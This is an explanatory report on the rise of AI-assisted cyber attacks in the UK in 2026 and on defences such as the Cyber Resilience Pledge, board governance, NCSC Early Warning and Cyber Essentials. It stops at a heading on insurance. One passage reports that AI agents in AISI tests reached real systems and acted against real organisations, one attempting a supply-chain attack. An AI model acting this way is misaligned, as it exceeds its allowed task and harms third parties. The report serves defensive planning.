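On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The attackers use agentic frameworks, software packages that let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion with little human direction. Security professionals originally built these packages to test their clients' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC put the rise largely down to the frameworks being widely available and easy to combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer cannot monitor or block criminal use. The resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

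The best-known framework is Artex. Attackers reportedly used it in October to break into the European Commission's systems, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it. The NCSC named five others and expects the popular tools to keep changing.

The NCSC said that these frameworks work faster than human attackers who don't use them, search exhaustively, and are cheap to run at scale. But it said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave the AI only what a typical attacker would already have. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, had made the same point ten days earlier in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). He wrote that the intrusions were fast and large in scale, but that the vulnerabilities were "low sophistication and well understood". He warned that organisations without strong operational discipline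 could be overwhelmed. A small security team that can deal with any one of these attacks may still be unable to keep up with all of them.

The NCSC says the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, which helps defenders. Investigators will also recognise an attack by a noisy framework more easily than one in which a careful criminal used a chatbot to write a script, so the NCSC may undercount the quieter uses of AI. Martin's report gives no figure for the rise.

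AI models have also broken into real organisations without any criminal directing them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In August, AISI disclosed that it had given AI agents internet access for a test and that, in a few runs, they took action against real people and organisations. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches victims through software or services they trust. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

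These accidents are useful evidence because they involved some of the most advanced models and real targets. The models could do much harder things in simulations, but easier methods were mostly enough on the open internet. Criminals looking for the easiest way in will often find the same openings.

Attacks rose several months after the ministers' warning. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but in late September observers had still not seen a comparable rise in attacks. One possible reason is that strong capabilities take time to reach models that anyone can use. AISI found this summer that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to 10 months through most of 2025. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so by this measure open models would have caught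 up with it between August and November. The timing fits the NCSC's observations but does not prove the connection, and AISI found in July that Kimi K3, another open model, still trailed the leading US models.

### The stages of an attack

AI does not help equally at every point in an attack, and the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

AI has made it easier for criminals to choose targets. They have long scanned the internet for exposed systems, but an AI agent can search more thoroughly and follow up what it finds. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found in minutes. Being obscure therefore protects a small firm less than it did, and the main limit on what an attacker can find is what the firm has left reachable from the internet. AI has not changed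 what attackers want, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally, so an extortionist will still prefer a victim who can pay.

There is less evidence about the use of AI to deceive staff. Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks* summarises the agency's 2025 view that generative AI was already making phishing more convincing. A model can write fluent messages in any language and tailor each one to its recipient, at almost no cost. But AISI's ranges contain no staff, so they do not test deception, and the share of businesses reporting phishing in the government's survey has fallen. Better messages may deceive more people in each campaign, which the survey would not show. A stolen password is also of limited use if the firm requires multi-factor authentication.

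Of the stages of an attack, the newest models have made the most difference to finding vulnerabilities. Many attacks exploit known vulnerabilities for which the victim has not installed the available patch. UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* reports that by 2025 the time between the disclosure of such a vulnerability and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and that the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. Jarvis said in April that, during testing, Mythos had found thousands of zero-days (vulnerabilities with no patch yet) across major operating systems, including some that human experts had missed for more than two decades.

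Defenders have also used AI to find security flaws. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne credited AI with helping to find and fix them faster, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack on a system that matters. But every patch gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes, so firms that are slow to update could become worse off as the number of patches grows.

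AISI's ranges provide little evidence about how well AI can break into a network. The models start inside the network in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and the set-up mistake gave them a head start in Zero Energy. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with an existing foothold. The evidence for this stage therefore comes mostly from real systems, where AI agents have got in through exposed credentials and familiar weaknesses. Even state-linked hackers often enter through internet-facing systems, using vulnerabilities that the victim could have patched. AI lets attackers try more of these openings in less time, but if a firm has closed them, the attacker has to find a harder way in.

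The ranges are best at measuring how well a model spreads through a network. Moving from one machine to the next used to take a skilled person many hours, and a shortage of such people limited how many companies a gang could attack at once. The results for The Last Ones and Zero Energy suggest that a model can now do this work alone in at least some networks. Nobody has publicly measured how well it would do against a team that notices the intrusion and starts shutting off accounts and machines. The median run in Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, which would give such a team some time to act if somebody was on duty overnight.

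There is hardly any public evidence of how AI has changed the final stage of an attack, when criminals steal data or encrypt it for ransom. Zero Energy ended when the model gained administrative control, so it did not test whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. Someone with that level of control could probably steal or encrypt a great deal of data. The NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. A criminal still has to persuade the victim to pay, and a firm that can restore its systems has less reason to do so.

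### How the NCSC's assessments have changed

The NCSC explains in its 2025 assessment of AI that words such as "likely" have fixed meanings in its formal assessments. This lets readers check the forecasts later. On the government's scale, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%, "highly likely" roughly 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent, more effective and harder to detect by 2027, according to Electronic Specifier's summary. Attacks have started to become more frequent, but so far they have not become harder to detect. The frameworks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 were easy to spot, though it has warned that this may change if later versions are designed to be stealthier.

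The NCSC now looks ahead to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). Its forecasts for that year mostly concern old weaknesses. In June, Horne said attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in outdated technology at scale, according to RUSI. By November, the agency also expected China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports that the agency also thought AI was highly likely to increase the efficiency and scale of ransomware and of attempts to deceive people.

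The NCSC's statements about whether AI favours attackers or defenders differ partly because of timescale. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Six weeks later, the agency's annual review said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own their systems and can monitor and change them, which should favour them in the long run. But a company cannot use AI agents on its own network as freely as a criminal can, because a mistake might stop the business, and automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The review also said that defenders would need investment and discipline to realise their advantage.

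The strongest warning came on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency urged IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that NCSC also thought risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were likely to be out of date, though none of its advice was new.

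### Whether basic controls are enough

People draw opposite conclusions from this evidence about basic controls, meaning measures such as prompt patching, strong authentication and careful configuration.

The NCSC holds that such controls matter more than ever, and ministers take the same position in their open letter, according to DSIT's summary. The attacks seen so far support this view. The NCSC says that good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, and AI agents that reached real systems during tests mostly did so by basic means. If attackers can now try every possible way in, leaving one open is more dangerous than when they could try only a few.

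The other view, which Jarvis took when announcing the pledge, is that AI will find new vulnerabilities faster than firms can fix them. Firms can't patch a vulnerability until a fix exists, and a company with hundreds of systems may then need days or weeks to test and install it. Zero Energy adds to the concern, because AISI followed many standard defensive practices in building it and the models still found routes that nobody had planted.

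Zero Energy is weaker evidence against basic controls than it first appears. The missing patches, the disabled protection and the set-up mistake made the attack easier, and AISI has not published a comparison showing how the models would do without those advantages. Basic controls also give some protection against a zero-day. Attackers cannot directly use an unknown weakness in a system they cannot reach, and they gain less access by taking over an account with few privileges.

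The NCSC's position fits the evidence better for attacks on businesses up to the end of 2026, but this may not last. The most capable models are behind safeguards today. If open models continue to trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, models comparable to the two Astra models could be available to anyone in the first half of 2027. The first signatories' annual progress updates also start to fall due then. A firm that has basic defences in place by that time will have dealt with the attacks the NCSC is seeing now, but it should also plan for an intruder who gets past those defences.

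## Signing the pledge, preparing the board and joining Early Warning

Organisations of any size or sector can sign the pledge, though the government designed it mainly for medium and large ones. DCMS updates the public list of signatories quarterly, so new signatories may wait up to three months to appear. More than 140 firms had signed by mid-September 2026, according to DCMS.

### What the declaration commits a firm to

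The UK government's web page for the pledge omits two of the standard declaration's commitments: publishing a progress update every year and having the board discuss the supplier audit results.

The last two sentences of the UK government's declaration commit a signatory to "positive and meaningful steps" towards carrying out the three actions in full, and to explaining promptly to the government if it has been unable to do any of them. A signatory that misses a deadline is arguably still acting in good faith if it explains why, but if it keeps quiet it also breaks its promise to explain.

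The template has no space for a date. *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge*, the declaration published by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, reproduces the standard text above James Harris's name but does not give the date of signing. Every deadline runs from that date, so a customer reading the page cannot work out when each action is due. A firm can fix this by adding the date to its own copy.

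### Reasons to sign and reasons to hesitate

In return, the UK government mainly offers publicity. In its information pack, it says it will look for opportunities to recognise organisations that can show they carried out the actions on time. It also argues that signing will build trust with customers and set a firm apart from its competitors. The pack offers no money and no advantage in bidding for public contracts. The free Cyber Essentials certification that DCMS introduced in November is a more tangible benefit, but it goes to signatories' smaller suppliers.

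Being on the list may not impress customers much, because they learn only what a supplier has promised, and the scheme has no means of enforcement. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) points out that the outsourcing company Capita was among the first signatories despite recent data breaches and a substantial fine. Capita's signing is reasonable, since a company that has suffered a breach has good reason to improve.

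For many firms, the pledge's internal effect will matter more. A security team that has struggled to get time on the board's agenda can point to a public commitment with the chair's name on it.

The main argument against signing is the amount of work. Early Warning takes minutes to join, but carrying out the whole Code and auditing every supplier could take a large company many months. A firm not ready to start on those two tasks would do better to wait. In the meantime, it can use the Code, the training and Early Warning, which are free and open to organisations that have not signed.

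Some companies worry that a public signature will attract attackers. The UK government's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) says there is no evidence of this, because most attacks exploit known vulnerabilities wherever they occur rather than targeting particular companies. That is less true of state-linked hackers, who often choose their victims, but they would learn very little from a declaration whose wording is the same for every signatory.

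A stronger objection comes from large firms that already meet stricter standards. Many are certified to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or follow the framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. Their security chiefs may reasonably ask what the pledge would add. In the information pack, the government directs them to free documents that map the Code to other standards, and says that firms following some of those standards may need to take a few more actions. The mapping is only a starting point. The UK government describes its comparison of the Code with the World Economic Forum's principles for boards, for example, as illustrative and not authoritative.

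The objection is persuasive for technical controls but less so for the board's own work. A company can have excellent security staff and a valid certificate even if its directors have never rehearsed their response to an attack. Gaps are most likely in the Code's more specific actions, such as formal quarterly reports to the board. A firm's own certificate also does not show which of its suppliers have basic controls. The board action should therefore take fairly little work for a company that already follows ISO 27001 closely, and most of the effort will go into suppliers.

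A firm that declines to sign may still be expected to follow the Code. The *Provision 29 Mythbuster* from the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees corporate governance, says the ICO now expects organisations that use or store personal data to have implemented the Code's actions. Almost every employer holds such data. An expert at RUSI told The Record that in UK cyber policy a voluntary pledge is often a step towards regulation, so work done now may save time later.

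### The deadlines for a firm that signs on 1 September 2026

| Date | What the firm must have done | What DCMS can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Signed the declaration and returned it | The declaration itself |
| 1 October 2026 | Registered for Early Warning | The registration |
| 1 November 2026 | Published the declaration and joined the Supplier Check Tool | The firm's website and the registration |
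| 1 December 2026 | Trained every board member | Probably only what the firm reports |
| September 2027 | Published an update on its progress | The annual report or website |
| No deadline | Carried out every action in the Code | Mainly what the firm publishes |
| No deadline | Audited its suppliers and discussed the results at board level | Mainly what the firm publishes |

The two largest tasks, changing how the board works and finding out about suppliers, have no deadline. A firm could meet every date in the table up to December without doing either. It could also describe both as under way in an update in September 2027.

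A firm that intends to keep the pledge should therefore set its own dates. It might compare its current practice with the Code before the December deadline, while directors still remember the training well, and aim to finish work on the Code and the supplier audit in time for the first public update. If it cannot, it can publish what remains and when it expects to finish.

A firm can easily meet the fixed deadlines if it starts early. The company secretary should arrange the directors' training in the week of signing, because their diaries fill up. Staff should start listing the firm's internet addresses that same week, because Early Warning comes first. In this example 1 November is a Sunday, so the practical deadline for the website and the Supplier Check Tool is Friday 30 October.

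The government expects signatories to reaffirm the pledge annually, and board members must repeat the training each year. Ministers may revise the actions after 12 months, so a firm should check whether the terms have changed before it reaffirms.

### What the Code requires of a board

The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) contains 22 actions under five principles. Sixteen of them require the board to "gain assurance", which the glossary defines as obtaining and maintaining "confidence or verification" that systems, processes or controls work and meet the required standard. Directors can leave technical work such as configuring firewalls to others, but they must find out whether it has been done properly, often through audits, reviews or outside checks.

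The definition allows a weak reading, in which a board may feel confident because its head of IT says the backups are fine. Asking for the result of the last full restoration would give the board something it can verify, and it should want verification for anything the business could not operate without.

**Risk management** has five actions. The board makes sure the firm has identified its most important processes, information and services. It agrees which senior person owns cyber risk and checks that this risk is part of the firm's wider risk management. It sets how much risk the firm will accept in pursuit of its goals (its risk appetite) and checks that there is a plan for staying within that limit. It also makes sure that staff assess each supplier in proportion to the risk it poses, and that regular risk assessments take account of changes in the business, technology, regulation and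 threats.

Risk appetite is the hardest of these to define. A statement that the company has "a low tolerance for cyber risk" is too vague for staff to act on. Suppose an online retailer instead decides that it can survive 24 hours without taking orders, then learns that its last test restoration took four days. The board can then choose to pay for faster recovery, arrange another way to take orders, or accept the longer outage and record why.

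Given the NCSC's December warning about outdated risk analyses, a board whose last assessment predates Mythos should ask for a new one.

**Strategy** has four actions. The firm needs a cyber strategy that fits its wider plans, matches its risk appetite and meets its legal obligations. The board must also check that money and staff go to the agreed risks and that the strategy is achieving its aims. The retailer's directors would need to know whether its recovery time had fallen from four days to one and, if not, why. They could not learn this from a list of products bought during the year.

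**People** covers the behaviour of staff and directors. The board promotes a culture in which people take responsibility for security, and checks that policies support it. Directors improve their own knowledge and look after the data and devices they use. They also use suitable measures to check that staff training works. The number of employees who report a simulated phishing email, and how quickly they do so, is a more useful measure than the proportion who have completed a course, which is easy to count but a poor guide to what they would do in an attack. Quick reporting matters because it gives the security team time to warn everyone else.

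**Incident planning, response and recovery** begins with a plan for handling an attack on critical systems. The organisation must rehearse the plan at least once a year with the relevant people inside and outside the firm, and improve it using the lessons learned. During an incident, directors take responsibility for their regulatory duties, such as reporting, and support important decisions and public statements. Afterwards, the board makes sure a review informs future risk assessments, plans and rehearsals.

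Under **assurance and oversight**, the board must define who is responsible for cyber security, including one owner among the executives and another among the non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not run the company. The board requires formal reports at least quarterly, chooses what they will measure, and agrees a tolerance for each measure. It talks regularly with the chief information security officer or equivalent. It also checks that the firm's audits cover cyber security and that senior executives know the relevant rules and codes.

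### What the training covers

The NCSC's Cyber Governance Training follows the Code's five principles, according to ISMS.online. It aims to explain why the actions matter and how directors can take them. The NCSC's *Cyber Security Toolkit for Boards* gives more detailed guidance on subjects such as identifying critical assets, understanding threats, working with suppliers and directors' legal duties.

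Every board member, including non-executives, must take the training. A multinational whose board sits outside the UK may use equivalent training from its own country if that training supports the Code's principles. The declaration does not deal with directors who join after the three-month deadline, so the simplest solution is to make the course part of their induction.

Training helps directors ask better questions, but a board that has only completed the course has carried out at most one of the Code's 22 actions.

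### How to tell whether a board has done the work

Survey evidence suggests that firms often say cyber security matters without making a board member responsible for it. In the latest Breaches Survey, 72% of businesses called it a high priority for senior management, according to techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). That is more than twice the share with a board member responsible for it. Part of the gap is due to very small firms, which may have no real board, but many large businesses had not made a board member responsible either.

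These figures describe what firms say about their boards and how they assign responsibility. They do not show whether directors challenge what they are told, or whether a more active board reduces the harm from attacks. Firms that already take security seriously are more likely to appoint a responsible director, so simply comparing attack rates between firms would not show the board's effect.

A firm's own records are better evidence of what its board has done. The Code does not specify which records to keep, but some are much more convincing than others.

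| Code action | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set a risk appetite | A statement that the firm takes cyber risk seriously | A maximum outage for each critical service, and a funded plan to meet it |
| Train directors | Completion records | Completion records, and minutes showing directors questioning the firm's plans |
| Rehearse an attack | A list of who attended | A report of what went wrong, changes to the plan and a date for retesting |
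| Receive quarterly reports | The number of attacks blocked | Agreed measures and limits, and a record of what the board did when the firm exceeded one |
| Review incidents | A note that the incident is closed | The cause, the fix, who is responsible for it and proof that it works |

Minutes need not be long, but "The board noted the cyber update" doesn't show whether the board discussed the update carefully or at all. A more useful entry would record, for example, that 40 servers were missing urgent patches when the limit was ten, that the board approved overtime to fix them, and that the head of IT would report back within two weeks. An auditor could then check whether the work was done.

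Preparedness is harder to fake in a rehearsal. In a useful one, the directors might learn at 7am that ransomware has locked the company's email, payroll and ordering systems. They have to reach one another without company email, decide who may shut down the website, and agree what to tell customers. The facilitator then announces that the main IT supplier is also offline. If nobody has the supplier's emergency number on paper, the firm can fix that the same afternoon.

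As well as testing the plan through a tabletop discussion, the firm should restore at least one critical system from its backups and compare the time taken with the board's limit. Discussion alone is not enough to show that the technology can be recovered. In terms of the Code, the restoration tests one of the assumptions behind the plan.

Directors may worry that publishing such evidence would help attackers. The FRC has heard the same concern about Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, under which boards declare whether their company's most important controls were effective. It advises boards to explain how they checked the controls and what they concluded, without giving technical details. It adds that a breach does not automatically mean a control failed, and that declaring controls effective does not rule out a breach.

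The same approach would work for the pledge's annual update. A company could report that it had rehearsed a ransomware attack, found that recovery took too long, and paid for improvements. It would not need to name its backup software or the systems that took longest to recover. If the update said only that the company "remains committed to cyber resilience", it would be public, but readers could not tell what the board had done.

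### How Early Warning works

To join Early Warning, a firm creates a free account on MyNCSC, the NCSC's online portal. According to the NCSC, the firm enters its name, its public IP addresses and domain names, and at least a name and email address for each person who should receive alerts. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection, and a domain is a name such as the one in a company's web address. Any UK organisation with a domain or a fixed IP address can join.

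To prove that it owns each domain, a firm must also add an entry to the domain's public settings. *NCSC Early Warning*, a setup guide by the IT company Lineal, warns users not to register anything they do not own or have permission to monitor.

The government says registration takes five minutes, which may be true for a company with one office and one website. A large group may need days to list every address used by its offices, data centres and subsidiaries. The effort is worthwhile because a firm cannot properly protect systems it does not know it has connected to the internet.

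The NCSC combines its own information with public, commercial and closed sources, including some feeds unavailable elsewhere, according to Business Wales' *The NCSC's Early Warning service*. These feeds contain millions of events a day. Slaughter and May explain that the service compares these events with the IP addresses and domains that firms have registered, and passes on those that match. For example, a report that an infected computer has contacted a criminal's server includes the IP address the computer connected from. If that address belongs to a registered firm, the NCSC can alert the firm.

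Firms may receive several kinds of alert:

- **Incident notifications** suggest that an attacker or malicious software is already active in the firm's systems.
- **Network abuse reports** mean that someone may be using the firm's connection for malicious activity, such as attacking others.
- **Vulnerability and open port alerts** identify a weak or unnecessarily exposed service that an attacker could reach from the internet.

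The Department for Education's *Early warning service*, a guide for schools and colleges, also lists passwords and other login details found in data breaches among the things the service reports. When the service began, it sent threat alerts daily and vulnerability alerts weekly, according to *New Early Warning service to help defend against cyber attacks*, a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland. The NCSC later started grading alerts, with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The grades help a small team decide which alert to investigate first.

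The NCSC has also introduced Proactive Notifications, a separate service that warns organisations about vulnerabilities. According to CyberMaterial, it does not cover every system or weakness, and the NCSC advises organisations to join Early Warning as well.

### From an alert to a response

Suppose a wholesaler with 400 staff has registered its head office's IP address. On Tuesday morning it receives an alert that a computer using that address contacted a known malware server at 11.42 the previous night. A sensible response would go roughly like this:

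1. **Find the computer.** Everyone at head office shares the same public address, so the alert does not identify the machine. An analyst searches the firewall's records for the connection and traces it to a laptop in the accounts department.
2. **Contain the problem.** The analyst disconnects the laptop from the network but leaves it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence. The IT team resets the user's password and signs the account out everywhere.
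3. **Look for other victims.** The team searches for any other machine that contacted the same server. It finds one, a file server, and isolates that too. It also checks that the backups are intact and out of the attacker's reach.
4. **Find the way in.** The laptop's user had opened an attachment in a phishing email. The team removes the same email from other staff's inboxes and blocks the sender.
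5. **Decide whom to tell.** Managers establish whether the attacker took personal data and whether the firm must report the breach to the ICO.
6. **Learn from it.** The next quarterly report tells the board how long each step took. If the analyst needed five hours to find the laptop, the board may decide to pay for better monitoring.

The first step would be much harder if the wholesaler did not keep firewall records. It would know that one of several hundred computers was probably infected, but might have to examine them all. Before relying on Early Warning, a firm should check that it can trace a connection from the previous day to a particular machine. It can test this by picking a harmless connection and asking the IT team to find the computer that made it.

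Some alerts will turn out to be harmless or out of date. The firm should still record how it reached that conclusion so that someone else can check the decision if the activity continues.

### Users and evidence of effect

Early Warning had 13,178 registered organisations and sent 316,343 alerts, according to HSToday's summary of the NCSC's 2025 annual review. The number of users had grown about 69% from 7,819 at the end of 2022. Even if every user were a business, they would make up less than 1% of the UK's 1.4 million businesses with employees.

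The published alert figures do not show whether the service has become busier. The 2025 total works out at about 24 alerts per organisation. The NCSC's review (2022) referred to six million alerts a month for 7,500 members, or 800 each. ThreatCluster's *NCSC Early Warning service*, a copy of text from the agency's website, gives an average of 2,000 alerts a month across all users. The NCSC must have counted different things, perhaps individual events in one case and messages to users in another.

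The most informative figures are older, from 2022, when the NCSC alerted more than 5,900 users to events on their networks and over 2,200 to vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *British intelligence is tipping off ransomware targets to disrupt attacks*. It told 570 about active malware infections, and 56 received automated alerts about the kind of malware that often precedes ransomware. Serious alerts were rare enough that staff could easily stop paying attention, as only about one user in 140 received a pre-ransomware alert that year.

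Some evidence suggests that these alerts prevent attacks, but nobody has measured the effect. Anonymous sources familiar with the system told The Record that it had almost certainly stopped a significant number of ransomware attacks. An NCSC spokesperson was more cautious, saying the agency often does not find out whether a warning arrived in time or whether the organisation acted on it.

The Record also found that only about 2% of affected organisations received a tip-off when the system detected something. The NCSC could not always tell which organisation an address belonged to. When it could, it often struggled to find the right contact, or the person who answered thought the call was a scam. In some cases the attackers had deployed ransomware by the time officials reached the right person. The best reason to join is that registration solves much of this problem, although the overall effect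 is unknown.

### How a registered firm can still miss an attack

Incomplete registration is the easiest failure to overlook because the firm gets no sign that anything is missing. It might register its main website but forget an old server or the network of a business it bought last year. Staff working from home also connect through addresses the firm does not own. The firm should check its registration against its list of internet-facing systems at least every quarter, and whenever it opens an office, buys a company or changes internet provider.

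Alerts can also go unread, for example if the only contact leaves the company and warnings keep arriving in their old mailbox. A firm should register a shared mailbox as well as named people, and decide who checks it at weekends and during holidays. It should also give reception staff a way to verify callers who claim to work for the NCSC. DCMS can check that a firm has registered, but that does not show whether anyone reads the alerts.

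Early Warning will miss some attacks because it can only match activity that one of its sources has observed, and a criminal's new server may not be in any of them. The service also has little chance of detecting an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and moves between machines inside the firm's network. In the attack on Advanced, an alert might have helped if the customer account's password had already appeared in a known data breach, but not if the attacker had only just stolen it.

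AI makes the timing of alerts a bigger problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run in the Zero Energy test took about 15 hours, and an attack that fast could succeed between one daily alert and the next. A weekly list of vulnerabilities is also too slow for a firm trying to follow the NCSC's latest advice to patch within hours. The firm needs its own monitoring to catch an intruder overnight, and it should subscribe to its software suppliers' security notices to learn of urgent patches the day they come out.

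## What Cyber Essentials requires and how well it works

The five controls behind Cyber Essentials close weaknesses that attackers commonly use, so there is good reason to think they prevent attacks, but it is much less certain how many. The two figures the government cites most, 92% fewer insurance claims and up to 80% fewer incidents, come from comparisons that cannot separate the certificate's effect from other differences between firms.

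The scheme grew out of investigations by CESG, a forerunner of the NCSC, into attacks on several large organisations. According to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, CESG judged that the attackers were capable but had used ordinary techniques, and that one or more of five controls would have stopped them. The government launched the certificate in 2014 with those five controls and has kept them since. The NCSC owns the scheme, and the company IASME runs it through a network of certification bodies.

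### What the certificate covers

The NCSC revises the detailed requirements every year. Version 3.3 applies to new certifications from 27 April 2026, according to GRC Solutions' *The Cyber Essentials scheme's 2026 update*.

An applicant first decides which systems the certificate will cover. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the text of the requirements, recommends including the whole organisation. A firm may certify only one part if a firewall or similar barrier separates its network from the rest. The firm cannot leave out laptops and other devices that staff use, or any cloud service that holds its data. Employees' own phones are included if used for work email or files, but not if used only for calls, texts or login codes.

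Intercity Technology's *Why the Cyber Essentials changes catch organisations out* reports that IASME has become less tolerant of applicants excluding systems with only a loose justification. A customer should still check what a supplier's certificate covers, because a certificate for the head office doesn't show whether a warehouse on a separate network meets the requirements.

### The five controls

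**Firewalls** filter traffic between a firm's devices and the internet. A firewall must protect every device and block unauthenticated incoming connections by default. An authorised person must approve each exception and record why the business needs it. The firm must keep the firewall's settings page off the internet unless it has a documented need and adds further protection, such as multi-factor authentication. These rules defend against attackers who scan the internet for exposed services. A firm could fail the assessment because an engineer opened a connection for a supplier's remote support and nobody closed it afterwards.

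**Secure configuration** means changing the settings that devices and software arrive with. The firm must remove accounts and programs it does not need, replace default or guessable passwords, and stop files from running automatically. Laptops and phones must lock and require a PIN or password of at least six characters to open, with a limit on guesses. These steps stop attackers from getting in with a factory password that anyone can look up. Applicants are most likely to overlook equipment they don't think of as a computer, or a guest account that came with a new machine.

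**Security update management** has the strictest deadline. A firm must install an update within 14 days of its release if any of these is true:

- the software's maker describes the vulnerability as critical or high risk;
- the vulnerability scores 7 or more out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale;
- the maker gives no details of how serious it is.

If an update fixes several problems and only one is serious, the deadline applies to the whole update. The firm must also turn on automatic updates where it can. It must remove software that the maker no longer supports, unless it cuts that software off from the internet and excludes it from the certificate. This control protects against attackers who exploit known vulnerabilities. It also covers the software inside routers and firewalls, which firms often forget even when they remember Windows. Cyphere, a security company, warns that mistakes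 in patching that software can mean an automatic fail.

Fourteen days is a long time to allow for patching by the standards of late 2026. The NCSC chose the limit because it thought a longer one would be a serious risk and a shorter one might be impractical, but in December it urged IT teams to patch within hours. A firm can meet the certificate's rule while leaving a critical vulnerability unpatched for 13 days, so it would do better to treat 14 days as an upper limit and aim to patch sooner.

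**User access control** limits who can get into the firm's systems and what they can do there. Someone must approve each account, and the firm must close it when its user leaves. Administrators need a separate account for administrative work and must not use it for email or browsing. If an administrator opens a malicious attachment from that account, ransomware can encrypt far more than it could from an ordinary one.

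Cyber Essentials requires multi-factor authentication wherever it is available, and always for cloud services. The NCSC accepts codes sent by text message, though it prefers safer methods such as an app. Passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device, also count if they follow the FIDO2 standard. Where a password is the only protection, it must have at least 12 characters, or eight if the system blocks common passwords. The NCSC advises against making people change passwords regularly or include particular symbols.

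These rules mainly defend against stolen and guessed passwords. A cloud service is any shared online service that a firm logs into and that stores or processes the firm's data, so a small firm can easily fail by protecting its email but forgetting its online accounting package. The April update changed how assessors mark the questions on cloud services and multi-factor authentication, and Cyphere lists both among the possible causes of an automatic fail.

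**Malware protection** must be active on every device. On Windows and Mac computers, the firm can use anti-malware software if it is up to date, stops malicious code from running and blocks connections to malicious websites. On any device, the firm can instead allow only approved applications with a valid digital signature. Both methods help when someone opens an infected attachment. Anti-malware software is less effective against new malware, whereas an approved list blocks any program that is not on it. A firm could fail by assuming that phones need no protection or by letting staff install any app on them.

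These controls cover the missing multi-factor authentication and poor patching that the ICO found at Advanced. The NCSC strongly recommends backups but does not require them for certification, so a certified supplier may still be unable to recover from ransomware.

### Two levels, and what they cost

Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus have the same requirements but different assessments. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews the applicant's answers to questions about its systems. For Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the systems, according to DSIT. If an IT manager wrongly believes that every laptop is up to date, the applicant can pass the basic assessment in good faith, but the Plus audit will probably reveal the mistake.

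A firm starts by listing its devices, software and cloud services, and agrees with a certification body what the certificate will cover. It then compares its systems with the requirements. IASME's free readiness tool produces an action plan, and small firms can get a free 30-minute session with a Cyber Advisor, a consultant whose work the NCSC has approved. After fixing any gaps, the firm submits its answers and may have to supply evidence. It must pass the basic assessment before it can get Plus.

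The basic certificate costs £320 to £600 plus VAT, depending on the size of the organisation, and Plus costs from about £2,000, according to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. ISO 27001 certification costs much more, at about £6,000 for a micro business and £30,000 for a large organisation, according to *How do you become cyber certified*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ICAEW. None of these prices includes the cost of fixing problems. A firm whose computers no longer receive updates could spend far more on replacing them than on the certificate.

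Both certificates last 12 months. The assessor sees the firm's systems at one point in the year, so a customer has no assurance that a supplier certified in January was still patching promptly in October.

UK organisations that certify all their systems and have a turnover below £20 million also get £25,000 of cyber insurance with their certification. According to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*, a firm with a turnover of up to £10 million can raise this to £100,000 for about £306 a year or to £250,000 for £547. The free cover would be enough for most losses that small businesses report in the Breaches Survey, but it would do little for a firm that lost several weeks of trading.

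Many small firms leave their IT to an outside provider, and the NCSC has just launched a badge for providers' services that it has had assessed against Cyber Essentials. KBY Technologies' *Cyber Essentials Compatible Managed Service* notes that the badge covers one named service and does not certify the customer, who must still apply for its own certification.

### The insurance figure

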